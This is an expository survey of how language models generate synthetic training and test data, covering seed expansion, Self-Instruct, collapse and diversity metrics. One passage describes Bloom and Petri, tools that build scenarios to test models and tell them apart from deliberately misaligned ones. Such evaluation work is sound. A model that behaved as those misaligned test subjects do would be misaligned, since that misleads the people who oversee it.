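# Synthetic Datasets from Language Models: Seeds, Diversity and the Risk of Narrowing

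## How a model's output becomes a dataset

A synthetic text dataset is a collection of examples generated by a language model and used to train or test other models. The examples may be questions with answers, instructions with responses, film reviews with labels, or whole programming exercises. People usually start with a small set of human-written examples, called the seed set, and end with a collection hundreds of times larger. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) began with 175 tasks and finished with about 52,000. It is an open question how close such a collection comes to the variety of 52,000 human-written tasks, and how training on it affects models.

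Cost is the most obvious reason to generate data. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) reports that 3,000 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative cost $221 to $300 and took about 1,000 minutes with human annotators, against $14.37 and 46 minutes with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. But the GPT-3 data was worse. A classifier trained on 6,000 GPT-3 sentences reached 76% accuracy, while one trained on 3,000 human-labelled sentences reached 88%. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a price of about five cents for a machine-checked exercise in using a computer's command line, while human-written ones often cost hundreds of dollars or more.

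Sometimes the human text a developer needs does not exist or cannot be used. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, reproduces a projection in which model training uses up the stock of public human text around 2028, and *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a synthetic corpus meant to fill existing gaps in Portuguese web text. Privacy rules restrict other material, such as students' answers and conversations, and *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends simulated students as a substitute. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a generator can reproduce passages of the sensitive text in its own training data, so generated records are not automatically private. Evaluators want new test questions because old ones leak into training corpora. Developers also generate rare cases to fill out a category with too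 few real examples, although rare cases are what a generator is most likely to leave out.

### A distribution over texts

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, in the definition that Ott (2026), in *Context Collapse*, gives. A token is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole text is a product of one-step probabilities,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

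and the model computes these factors one at a time: given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To produce text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares drawing the next token to throwing a dart at random at a line of length one. The line is divided into pieces, one for each token, and each piece is as long as its token's probability. The token whose piece the dart hits comes next. The dart hits the longest piece most often, but not always.

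Temperature changes the probability of each token before one is sampled. The network produces a raw score $z$ for each token, and the probabilities are proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. In an example from *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the text so far is "The dog chased" and the candidates "cat", "ball" and "car" have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. At $T=1$ their probabilities are 66%, 24% and 10%. The same scores give 86%, 12% and 2% at $T=0.5$, and 50%, 30% and 19% at $T=2$. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 therefore makes "car" about five times less likely. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token instead of sampling.

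The mode of a distribution is its most probable outcome (a distribution with several separate peaks has several modes), and the tail is all its rare outcomes together. Both terms apply to single tokens and to whole texts. If the top token has a probability of 45% at every step, a sequence of seven top tokens turns up in only about one draw in 270. Aboulalaâ puts the probability of drawing from the tail at perhaps 3% per step, which makes at least one such draw practically certain over 500 tokens, and one absurd token can derail everything after it. Deployed systems therefore truncate the distribution, usually with top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 0.95 and discards the others. This has nearly only benefits for a reader who wants one good answer, but in a dataset of 50,000 examples it removes rare material along with the noise.

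Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Text with low perplexity is typical for the model, but not necessarily true or good. Dataset builders filter out text with high perplexity as incoherent, although coherent text can also have high perplexity if it is unusual.

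### Base models and tuned models

Pretraining on a large corpus produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may well continue with more questions. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. If that dataset pairs instructions with good responses, and especially if a further stage rewards the answers people prefer, the result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots.

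Preference training reshapes the distribution in a way that one can write down. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this stage. The usual training objective, as Aboulalaâ sets out, has the solution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ controls how tightly the training holds the model to its starting point. Take $\beta=0.1$ and two answers that were equally likely, with rewards 0.3 apart. At the solution the preferred answer is $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely as the other. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows how a mild preference among raters can turn into near-exclusion. In *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024), tuned models asked for biographies gave less varied ones than their base models did, and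 more examples in the prompt won back much of the variety.

### From seeds to student

A generation pipeline has a seed set, a prompt that presents some of the seeds and asks for more, a generator, a filter, and a student, which is the model trained on the result. Wang and colleagues started with 175 seed tasks that they and their labmates wrote. Each prompt showed the generator, base GPT-3, eight task instructions, and GPT-3 continued with new ones. Further prompts produced an input and an answer for each new instruction. The filter rejected any new instruction whose wording overlapped too heavily with one already in the pool. The rest joined the pool, which eventually became training data for the student, also GPT-3.

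Some pipelines use documents instead of tasks as seeds. The Portuguese corpus in *Tucano 2 Cool* draws on fifteen datasets, one of which, Cosmopedia-v2, was itself generated by a language model. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that runs a library of generators and verifiers over repeated rounds. In its terms, each pipeline has to balance grounding (staying faithful to the seed) with entropy (injecting variation). A pipeline with too much grounding just paraphrases its seeds, while too much entropy takes the output off topic.

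### Three loops

Discussions of "AI training on AI" often don't distinguish between a single round, a prompt loop and a training loop, though the three carry different risks.

In a single round, no output feeds back into the generator or the prompt, so every request is a fresh draw from the same distribution, which may contain very little variety. In *Invent a Dataset*, Singh, Djurisic and colleagues (2026) gave current commercial and open models a two-sentence description of a medical question-and-answer dataset, with no seeds. When they requested one pair at a time, a diversity score based on embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar texts close together) was 0.03 or below for every model tested. Requesting as many pairs as would fit in one reply scored best, presumably because the earlier pairs are then part of the text the model is continuing, so later ones can differ from them.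 Singh and colleagues work for Adaption, whose own generator ranks first in their comparison, so their ranking of products should be treated with some caution. The near-total repetition under one-at-a-time requests is easier to trust, since anyone with access to the same models can check it.

Mode collapse is a single model's tendency to give a few typical outputs again and again. Spot checks miss it because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, each repeated output can score well by itself, and the loss of variety shows only in the set as a whole. A single round of generation can also drift, meaning that its output differs from the human reference in tone or subject, whether or not it is less varied.

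The prompt loop returns generated items to the prompt as examples. Wang and colleagues used a mild form, in which each prompt contained six instructions from the human seeds and two from GPT-3's earlier output. The model's weights don't change, but its prompts do, so small tendencies in its output can compound. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest version, with no human examples in the prompt. Models rephrased a sentence, then repeatedly rephrased the result, for fifty rounds. With greedy decoding, the small model Qwen2.5-7B kept alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, the chains kept producing new sentences for much longer, and diversity could rise or fall depending on the temperature and the opening sentence.

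Li and colleagues ran a prompt loop for fifteen rounds, using the exercises that passed their checks as seeds for the next round, and grew 639 seeds into 37,484 exercises. They report no collapse. The spread over subject areas held steady, with an evenness score of 0.821 at the start and 0.817 at the end, partly because they assigned each exercise to the subject area of the original seed it descended from and capped how many exercises from one category could go forward. But the number of original seeds with descendants fell from 363 in the first round to 218 in the fifteenth, and the median similarity between an exercise and its nearest neighbour in the same round rose from 0.223 to 0.464. The exercises also became much harder, a drift that Li and colleagues wanted. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90% of a first-round sample within four attempts and 2.5% of a last-round one.

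In the training loop, a student trained on generated data becomes the generator for the next student. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training data at generation $t$ as a mixture,

$$D_t=(1-\lambda_t)\,D_0+\lambda_t\,p_{\theta_t},$$

where $D_0$ is the human distribution, $p_{\theta_t}$ the current model's, and $\lambda_t$ the synthetic share. Suppose that $\lambda_t=1$, so that no human data remains, and that one text in 1,000 concerns some rare subject. Even if the generator reproduces that proportion perfectly, a dataset of 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of missing the subject altogether, and a student that trains on nothing else has no way to recover it. A low temperature makes things worse, as Xie and Hu note, because it prunes the tail before the next training run begins. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) reports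 an experiment in which each generation trained only on the previous one's output. Diversity shrank to a single point by generation 39, even though the outputs became more often correct along the way. Mixing in fresh data slowed the decline.

Degradation of this sort over successive generations of models is called model collapse, and only the training loop can cause it. It is easily confused with mode collapse, partly because the literature uses the terms inconsistently. Ott lists several published definitions of model collapse, one of which is called "mode collapse", and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition yet. Mode collapse concerns a single model and can appear in any of the three arrangements, even when the model's training data contains no generated text. The two also interact, because a generator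 with mode collapse gives the next student a dataset in which rare outputs are already underrepresented. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on its own output only once, so their success is little evidence of what a tenth generation would be like.

### Four views

Some researchers conclude that a few human examples are enough, because a strong model already contains the variety and the seeds only have to direct it. Others conclude that instruction-tuned models repeat themselves whatever the seeds, so variety has to come from outside the generator. Those who study the training loop argue that training on generated data erodes the original distribution, starting with the tail. Their critics reply that this erosion, known as model collapse, is avoidable if developers keep the human data and add generated data to it. The first two views are mostly about single datasets and the other two are about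 successions of models, so one can consistently believe that tuned models repeat themselves badly and that model collapse is avoidable.

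## The view that a few human examples are enough

A large language model is trained on more kinds of text than any team of annotators could think up. If it can reproduce that variety on request, the human examples only have to show what kind of item to write and don't have to cover the variety themselves. A base model suits this method well because it continues patterns. After a numbered list of eight tasks, it will most likely produce a ninth. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this method seed expansion, as opposed to direct prompting, in which the model gets only a topic and a format.

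### Self-Instruct step by step

In the 2022 experiment that made the method popular, Wang and colleagues began each request to base GPT-3 with the line "Come up with a series of tasks:", followed by eight numbered example instructions and then "Task 9:". GPT-3 continued the list until it stopped or reached number 16. They drew the six human seeds and two generated instructions at random for each request. There are about 37 billion ways to pick six seeds out of 175, so the same prompt practically never came up twice. This variety probably mattered a good deal, because they sampled cautiously, with top-p set to 0.5, which discards up to half of the probability at every token.

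GPT-3 then judged whether each new instruction described a classification task, meaning one with a small fixed set of possible answers. The prompt included 31 seed instructions with the correct judgments as examples. GPT-3's judgment determined the order in which it wrote the rest of the item. For an ordinary task, such as sorting a list, it wrote the input first and then the output. This order gave lopsided data for classification tasks. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences without any. Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the order for these tasks, so that GPT-3 first wrote the possible labels and then an input to fit each one. GPT-3 could already write ungrammatical sentences, but it rarely did so until the prompt called for them.

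The last step threw out bad and repetitive items. It removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, which a text model can't handle, and identical inputs with contradictory outputs. It also removed near-duplicates, using a measure of shared wording called ROUGE-L. This measure depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For texts $a$ and $b$ with $|a|$ and $|b|$ words,

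$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b)=\frac{2\times\text{LCS}(a,b)}{|a|+|b|}.$$

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a new instruction joined the pool only if it scored below 0.7 against every instruction already there.

If the pool contains "Write a poem about the sea", the candidate "Write a short poem about the ocean" shares five words with it in the same order ("write a poem about the"). The two instructions are six and seven words long, so the score is 2 × 5 / 13 = 0.77 and the filter rejects the candidate. "Compose verses on the ocean" asks for much the same thing, but the only word in common is "the", so it scores 2 × 1 / 11 = 0.18 and passes. The filter can also wrongly reject an instruction such as "Write a poem about the war", which scores 0.83 although its subject is new. The filter therefore guarantees only that the instructions in the pool differ in wording. Measuring how many different tasks they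 represent requires another kind of measure, such as one based on embeddings.

The quota of six human seeds per prompt also shaped the result. If the program had drawn all eight examples at random from the whole pool, human seeds would soon have become rare. With 1,000 instructions in the pool, a prompt would have contained an average of 8 × 175 / 1,000 = 1.4 seeds. By the end, when the pool held 52,445 generated instructions and the 175 seeds, the average would have been 0.03, or one seed in every 38 prompts. Almost all the examples given to GPT-3 would have been its own output. The quota prevented this, but it also meant that the same 175 tasks influenced the output until the end.

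### What the data was worth

The dataset paired the 52,445 instructions with 82,439 inputs and outputs, and generating it cost about $600. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 items by hand. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the output was correct in only 58%, and only 54% were valid in every field.

Training on them still helped. Wang and colleagues tested the student, GPT-3, on Super-NaturalInstructions (SuperNI), a collection of language tasks, and scored its answers by their ROUGE-L overlap with reference answers. GPT-3's score on 119 tasks it had not trained on rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned with human demonstrations and private user data, scored 40.8. GPT-3 trained on 50,000 examples from an established human-made collection scored 37.9.

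The rise from 6.8 is less impressive than it looks, because untuned GPT-3 rambled and didn't stop after answering, which badly lowers an overlap score. T5-LM, also untuned and with a sixteenth as many parameters, scored 25.7. The gain on SuperNI also levelled off after a few hundred generated instructions, so variety in the rest of the 52,000 can't have contributed much to it. A better test was a set of 252 everyday tasks, such as writing emails or programs. On these, the student kept improving up to about 16,000 instructions and came within 5% of InstructGPT. However, members of the same group wrote the seeds and the test, and graded the answers. The seeds also resembled the everyday tasks more than they resembled SuperNI, with an average best-match ROUGE-L of 0.34 against 0.21.

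Most of the faults in the data were in the answers, so GPT-3 was evidently better at producing tasks than at solving them. When a newer InstructGPT model rewrote the answers and left the instructions and inputs unchanged, the student model's results improved by 10%.

### From 175 examples to 15

Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, used only 15 human examples, which they estimate a person could write in about an hour. They arranged these in five fixed prompts of three examples each and had text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, repeatedly write a fourth. Since the prompts never changed, the variety had to come from sampling, so they set top-p to 0.99, which excludes only the least likely tokens. For the answers, they used greedy decoding because they wanted accuracy. The model produced 68,478 examples, and rephrasing the instructions brought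 the total to 240,670.

The quality was similar to that of Self-Instruct, with 113 of 200 sampled examples correct. But the examples were surprisingly varied for such a small seed set. The 200 examples fell into 117 kinds of task, 85 of which occurred only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard formula for unseen categories, the chance that the next example would be a new kind was about 85 in 200, or 43%. Honovich and colleagues also found that the inputs were less similar to one another than those in the human-made SuperNI dataset.

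They then trained two copies of an 11-billion-parameter model, one on 64,000 of the generated examples and the other on 64,000 from SuperNI. Only the data differed, which makes this a cleaner comparison than any in *Self-Instruct*. The model trained on human data scored higher on SuperNI's own test tasks, 54.0 to 51.9. On LMentry, a test of elementary language skills, the model trained on generated data scored higher, 42.0 to 34.6, and reached 50.7 when its training data included the rephrased instructions. Results improved steadily with every doubling of the dataset up to 64,000 examples, so the five prompts were apparently still producing useful new examples. A generated example cost about two cents, against at least 50 cents for a human-written one.

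Wang and colleagues point out that the generator in *Unnatural Instructions* had already been instruction-tuned, so part of the human labour had taken place earlier, at OpenAI. An experiment by Honovich and colleagues shows how much this matters. When text-davinci-002 wrote everything, a student model trained on 2,000 examples scored 48.7. When base GPT-3 wrote the instructions and inputs and the tuned model wrote only the answers, the score was 44.2. When base GPT-3 wrote the answers as well, it was 4.1, mainly because GPT-3 often began with the right answer and then failed to stop. In 2022, at least, a few examples were enough to get varied tasks out of an untuned model, but usable answers had to come from a model trained with much more human data.

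*Alpaca*, the best-known product of the method, also relied on a tuned generator. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) took the same 175 seeds, used text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 examples for less than $500, and spent less than $100 training Meta's small model LLaMA 7B on them. Five of the researchers then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written them. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. With only 179 comparisons, this result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 43% to 58%, and the questions were everyday tasks from *Self-Instruct*, with one short exchange each. The result surprised Taori and colleagues, who warned that their evaluation might be too small and too uniform. They also noticed that Alpaca's answers were shorter than ChatGPT's, because training had passed on text-davinci-003's short style along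 with its abilities.

### Who writes the seeds

The 175 tasks behind both datasets came from one language-processing group at the University of Washington. Its members wrote 25 classification tasks and 150 others without consulting existing datasets, aiming for diverse and interesting uses. Wang and colleagues note that the subjects of the seed tasks influence the subjects of the generated ones. GPT-3 was more likely to write coding tasks when the prompt contained coding tasks.

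Some of the seeds are recognisably American. One is a question about whether the writer of a political opinion is a Democrat or a Republican, and another is a request for a person's US social security number. Sun, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*, used the same 175 tasks to build a Japanese dataset. GPT-4 translated them, two native speakers corrected the translations, and GPT-4 then wrote 52,000 new examples from prompts with three seeds each. Such corrections make the translations sound natural but don't change their American subject matter.

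The Japanese data worked well. With GPT-4 as the judge, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model trained on it had a win rate of 54% against text-davinci-003, compared with 33% for the same model trained on a machine translation of the Alpaca data. Sun and colleagues credit this to using GPT-4 and to generating the data directly in Japanese, but their comparison can't separate the two causes because an older, weaker model wrote the Alpaca data. The trained models' scores stopped rising at about 5,000 examples, a tenth of the dataset.

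*Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, rejects translated instructions because they carry over the framing and cultural references of the source language. Its seeds are topics from Romanian websites, which made the subjects local but left out whole types of request: very short questions, questions with no answer, casual conversation and elementary arithmetic. People make such requests of chatbots, but few web pages are about them. The developers had to use another model to write these examples without seeds.

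A detail of format can carry over from three examples to thousands. The examples in *Unnatural Instructions* had a field for constraints on the answer, such as "True or False only". In four of the five prompts, at least two of the three examples included a constraint, but in the remaining prompt only one did. When Honovich and colleagues generated 2,000 examples from each prompt separately, the prompt with only one constraint produced 1,376 examples without any, while none of the others produced more than 880. The model trained on its examples also scored lower, at 41.9 against 46.0 to 46.9 for the others. The other four prompts worked about equally well, and a mixture of all five did no better than any of them. This supports the view that a few seeds are enough, but when there are so few, one unlucky choice can affect the whole dataset.

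Some teams now have a language model draft the seed text and human raters edit it before generation starts, a practice that Van Duijn and colleagues describe. This saves effort, but a subject missing from the draft gets added only if an editor notices the gap. Other teams select seeds from large existing collections. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025) argues that the initial data largely determines how well the later synthesis works. The researchers picked 50,000 instructions that a model had trouble learning to follow, and added any instruction with a topic label that occurred fewer than 200 times in their collection. This selection deliberately puts rare material into the prompts, but a seed set that large is no longer "a few human examples".

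### Tests written by models

Developers also use generated data to test models. Perez and colleagues had language models write evaluation sets as early as 2022. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a recent tool of this kind, needs hardly any human examples. It starts from a description of one behaviour that a researcher wants to check for, generates scenarios in which the behaviour might occur, and measures how often and how severely it does. Gupta and colleagues published results for four behaviours in 16 models. Anthropic, which developed *Bloom*, wants to produce tests faster because hand-made ones take a long time to build and soon go out of date.

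A narrow test gives a reassuring result about situations it never included, which is a different harm from the gaps a narrow training set leaves in what a student learns. Gupta and colleagues report that Bloom's scores agree well with human judgements and reliably distinguish ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones. That is good evidence that the scoring works, but it doesn't show whether the scenarios cover enough situations. Developers have kept adding starting points to Petri, a related tool that explores a model's behaviour more openly. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios to its seed library.

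### Seed-based generation in 2025 and 2026

GPT-3 and its early tuned versions are long obsolete, and the original recipe is dated too. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) compared it with a version in which the generator reasons about two seed questions, writes a new question, and solves it step by step. They started from 893 difficult questions with checkable answers. The generator was Qwen3-4B, a small model, and the student was its base version. The scores are averages over four mathematics and science tests.

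| Training data | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.1% |
| The 893 seeds themselves | 893 | 44.6% |
| Self-Instruct | 5,000 | 42.7% |
| Self-Instruct, with reasoning for the answers only | 5,000 | 49.5% |
| Reasoning for questions and answers | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| The same, filtered | 2,926 | 57.2% |
| The same, filtered, larger set | 10,000 | 58.7% |

Training on 5,000 examples from the 2022 recipe gave a lower score than training on the 893 seeds they came from. With reasoning and filtering, the generated examples did better than the seeds, and they still gave 54.2% when Yu and colleagues cut the generated set to the size of the seed set. This may be partly because the seeds were too hard for such a small student model. The filter dropped any question where the generator's majority answer over several attempts differed from the answer it had given while writing the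 question, so the remaining questions were mostly within reach of a model of that size. An average test score can't show whether the generated questions were as varied as the seeds.

The pattern was similar for open-ended requests, where the seeds were about 4,000 messages from real chatbot users. After filtering, a student trained on plain Self-Instruct data had an average win rate of 49.1%, slightly below the 50.7% for one trained on filtered human messages, while the version with reasoning reached 54.7%. GPT-4 models judged the answers, and Yu and colleagues had to guard against the judges' bias toward long answers because the generated requests were more complex and drew longer ones.

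A tiny seed set can still be enough with the right generator. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 school mathematics problems from just three examples. When an instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote the problems, a small student model trained on them solved 17.8% of a standard test. When the base version of the same model wrote the problems, also from three examples, and the tuned version corrected them, the student solved 29.8%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to base models' more varied output, which fits the earlier finding that untuned GPT-3 could supply tasks but not answers.

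Researchers who want to challenge current models have partly replaced seed examples with documents. In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had Kimi-K2.6 write questions about more than 10,000 computer science papers. Although each paper was different, the model's first question was usually a general one about the overall content. With the 2025 method, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 68% on the questions and one with 397 billion scored 70%, so the questions hardly distinguished between them. Kulikov and colleagues therefore added a loop in which both models try each question and a judge scores the answers. The generator tries again from another angle until the large model averages at least 65%, the small one stays below 50%, and the gap is at least 20 points. The accepted questions took 6.6 attempts each on average and were about specific algorithm steps or numerical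 results.

Kulikov and colleagues trained the small model on 1,300 questions from each method. On a held-out set of the harder questions, its score rose from 0.37 to 0.50 with the 2025 method and to 0.63 with the loop. However, Kimi-K2.6 both wrote these questions and graded the answers. The legal version of the experiment is more convincing because it used an existing benchmark and GPT-5 as a second grader. There the 2025 method had the opposite fault, producing questions so hard that the small model often scored zero, and the loop made them easier. The small model then scored 0.44, compared with 0.38 with the 2025 method and 0.40 for the large model without extra training. In a third experiment, on mathematics and physics, the loop's advantage on an outside benchmark was under half a percentage point.

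In 2022, Self-Instruct produced 300 instructions for every human-written task. The more recent computer science experiment in *Autodata* used about eight human-written papers for every question it kept. Those papers already existed, so the method still needs very little new human work. But the subject matter now comes from the papers, whereas the original idea was that the model would supply it. Van Duijn and colleagues are sceptical of that idea in general, and write that generated data tends to lack diversity even when human data seeds it.

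Plain seed expansion is still used for narrower jobs. In *CPU-ARC* (2026), the developers had a few thousand real requests to a language model, too few to train a smaller model on. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about ten variants of each, keeping the instructions word for word and changing only the question or data they applied to. The expanded set can't cover more types of request than the original, but it doesn't need to for this purpose.

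## How diversity is measured against the seeds

Most of the evidence for seed expansion comes from student models' test scores, which reflect the variety of the data only indirectly. Direct measures can look at how much the generated texts differ from one another or how well they cover what people would have written. Only the second requires a human reference set, and the two can give different results. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, generated 1,793 requests for AI agents that call software functions. Their set scored as much more varied than the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a manually curated test. The higher score could mean that the generated requests cover more of what users ask for, or that they include more requests hardly anyone makes. Comparing the generated texts with one another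 can't show which.

### Variety within a dataset

The simplest measures count repeated wording. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and the distinct n-gram score is

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

Distinct-2 divides the number of different two-word runs in a dataset by the total number. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the war" contain ten runs, six of them different, so they score 0.6. Replacing the second instruction with "Compose verses on the ocean" raises the score to 1, because all nine runs are then different, even though the two instructions now ask for the same thing. Distinct n-gram scores share this weakness with the ROUGE-L filter in *Self-Instruct*. They also fall as a dataset grows, because common phrases recur, so they are only comparable between datasets of the same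 length.

The compression ratio measures repetition of any length:

$$\text{compression ratio}=\frac{\text{size of the dataset in bytes}}{\text{size after compression}}.$$

A program such as gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, and a high ratio means low variety. Ten megabytes that shrink to 2.5, for example, have a ratio of 4. Measuring this takes little computation and catches templates, such as thousands of answers with the same opening sentence. It misses paraphrases, and since gzip searches only about the last 32,000 characters, it also misses identical stories that are farther apart than that.

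Embeddings make it possible to compare meanings as well as words. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For $n$ texts with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$, the mean pairwise similarity is

$$\bar{s}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j),$$

and many papers report $1-\bar{s}$, the mean pairwise distance, as "diversity". It is a poor gauge of how many kinds of text there are. Suppose that a large dataset has $k$ equally common kinds, with identical texts within each kind and no similarity between kinds. The mean distance is then about $1-1/k$, which is 0.90 for ten kinds and 0.99 for a hundred. A tenfold loss of variety would lower the score by only 0.09.

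Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that would fall from 100 to 10 in this case. They borrowed the idea from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a population as an effective number of species. The calculation starts from a table $K$ of similarities, in which $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of texts $i$ and $j$ and every text has a similarity of 1 with itself. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, then

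$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big),$$

where $0\log 0$ counts as 0. The eigenvalues add up to 1, and each is roughly the share of the dataset that lies in one independent direction.

Take four texts that form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs:

$$\frac{K}{4}=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each pair contributes one eigenvalue of ½ and one of 0. The sum in the formula is therefore $-2\times\tfrac12\log\tfrac12=\log 2$, and the Vendi score is 2, meaning the four texts are as diverse as two completely different ones. If texts from different pairs had a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues would be 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the score would be 1.75.

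The Vendi score weights each kind of text by how common it is. If 99% of the texts in a dataset are identical and the other 1% are of one other kind, the score is 1.06. Removing that 1% would lower the score to 1.00, a change that would be easy to overlook in a real dataset. The score is therefore good for measuring how evenly the bulk of a dataset is spread out, but weak at detecting changes in its rare texts.

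Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, proposed DCScore, which starts from the same table of similarities. It treats every text as a category of its own and adds up the probabilities with which a classifier would match each text to itself:

$$\text{DCScore}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{K_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{K_{ij}/\tau}}.$$

The number $\tau$ is a temperature setting of the diversity measure, separate from the generator's sampling temperature. Its value greatly affects the measured diversity, as small examples show.

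| Four texts | Mean similarity | Vendi | DCScore, τ = 1 | DCScore, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.33 | 2.00 | 1.46 | 2.00 |
| All unrelated | 0.00 | 4.00 | 1.90 | 4.00 |

At $\tau=1$, four completely unrelated texts count as fewer than two. A very small $\tau$ inflates the count instead, so that at $\tau=0.001$ two paraphrases with a similarity of 0.99 count as two fully different texts. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that low values of $\tau$ weakened the agreement between DCScore and the generator's sampling temperature, and in some cases reversed it. The main advantage of DCScore is speed. For 64,000 film-review sentences and one common way of calculating similarity, it took 117 seconds and the Vendi score took 449, but with plain inner products between embeddings, the Vendi score was faster.

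### Do these scores track variety?

To test DCScore, their diversity measure, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues had two Llama 2 models generate datasets at 21 sampling temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, assuming that a higher temperature gives more varied text. DCScore and the Vendi score both had rank correlations with temperature of 0.98 or more, but distinct n-grams did nearly as well, at 0.97 to 0.99. The test was easy because a higher temperature changes the wording, and all three measures respond to wording.

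Three people also ranked some of the datasets by diversity. Their rankings correlated with DCScore at 0.79 to 0.90 and with the sampling temperature at 0.92 to 0.98. Agreement with DCScore was lower where many texts began the same way, apparently because people ignored the shared openings, which still affected the embeddings.

Classifier accuracy rose with DCScore within each generation method, but not between the two methods. Classifiers trained on text generated without examples reached 89% accuracy when that text had a DCScore of 482. Those trained on text generated from examples reached only 73%, although that text had a DCScore of 2,048. DCScore was therefore some help in choosing a temperature, but not in choosing a method.

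In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) put 21 measures through a harder test. They distinguish the number of categories in a dataset (variety), how evenly the texts are spread over them (balance) and how different the categories are (disparity). They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, changing only one of these properties at a time, for instance from 10 topics to 50, and checked whether the measures ranked the sets correctly. Graph Entropy, which they compute from a network that links the texts, did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order. The mean distance to the nearest neighbour reached 0.82 and the Vendi score 0.77.

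Mean pairwise distance, the most popular of the 21 measures, did about half as well on Wikipedia sentences as on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. They also found that every measure that responded strongly to one of the three properties also responded to at least one other. So if a synthetic dataset scores lower than a human one, the score alone can't show whether subjects are missing or just rarer.

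### Distance from a reference set

The most direct comparison with human text measures the distance from each generated text to its nearest neighbour among the seeds. The average of these distances shows how far the dataset has drifted from the seeds, but it can be tiny even when the dataset has lost most of their subjects. For example, if the seeds are 100 arithmetic questions and one poem, 50,000 generated arithmetic questions will all be close to a seed. The missing poem shows up only in the reverse calculation, which measures the distance from each seed to the nearest generated text.

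Precision and recall express the two directions as percentages. To compute precision, one draws a ball around each human text in the embedding space, just large enough to reach its $k$th nearest human neighbour, where $k$ is often 5. Precision is the share of generated texts that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of human texts that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated texts. *Exploring Precision and Recall* used both measures to compare tuned and base models.

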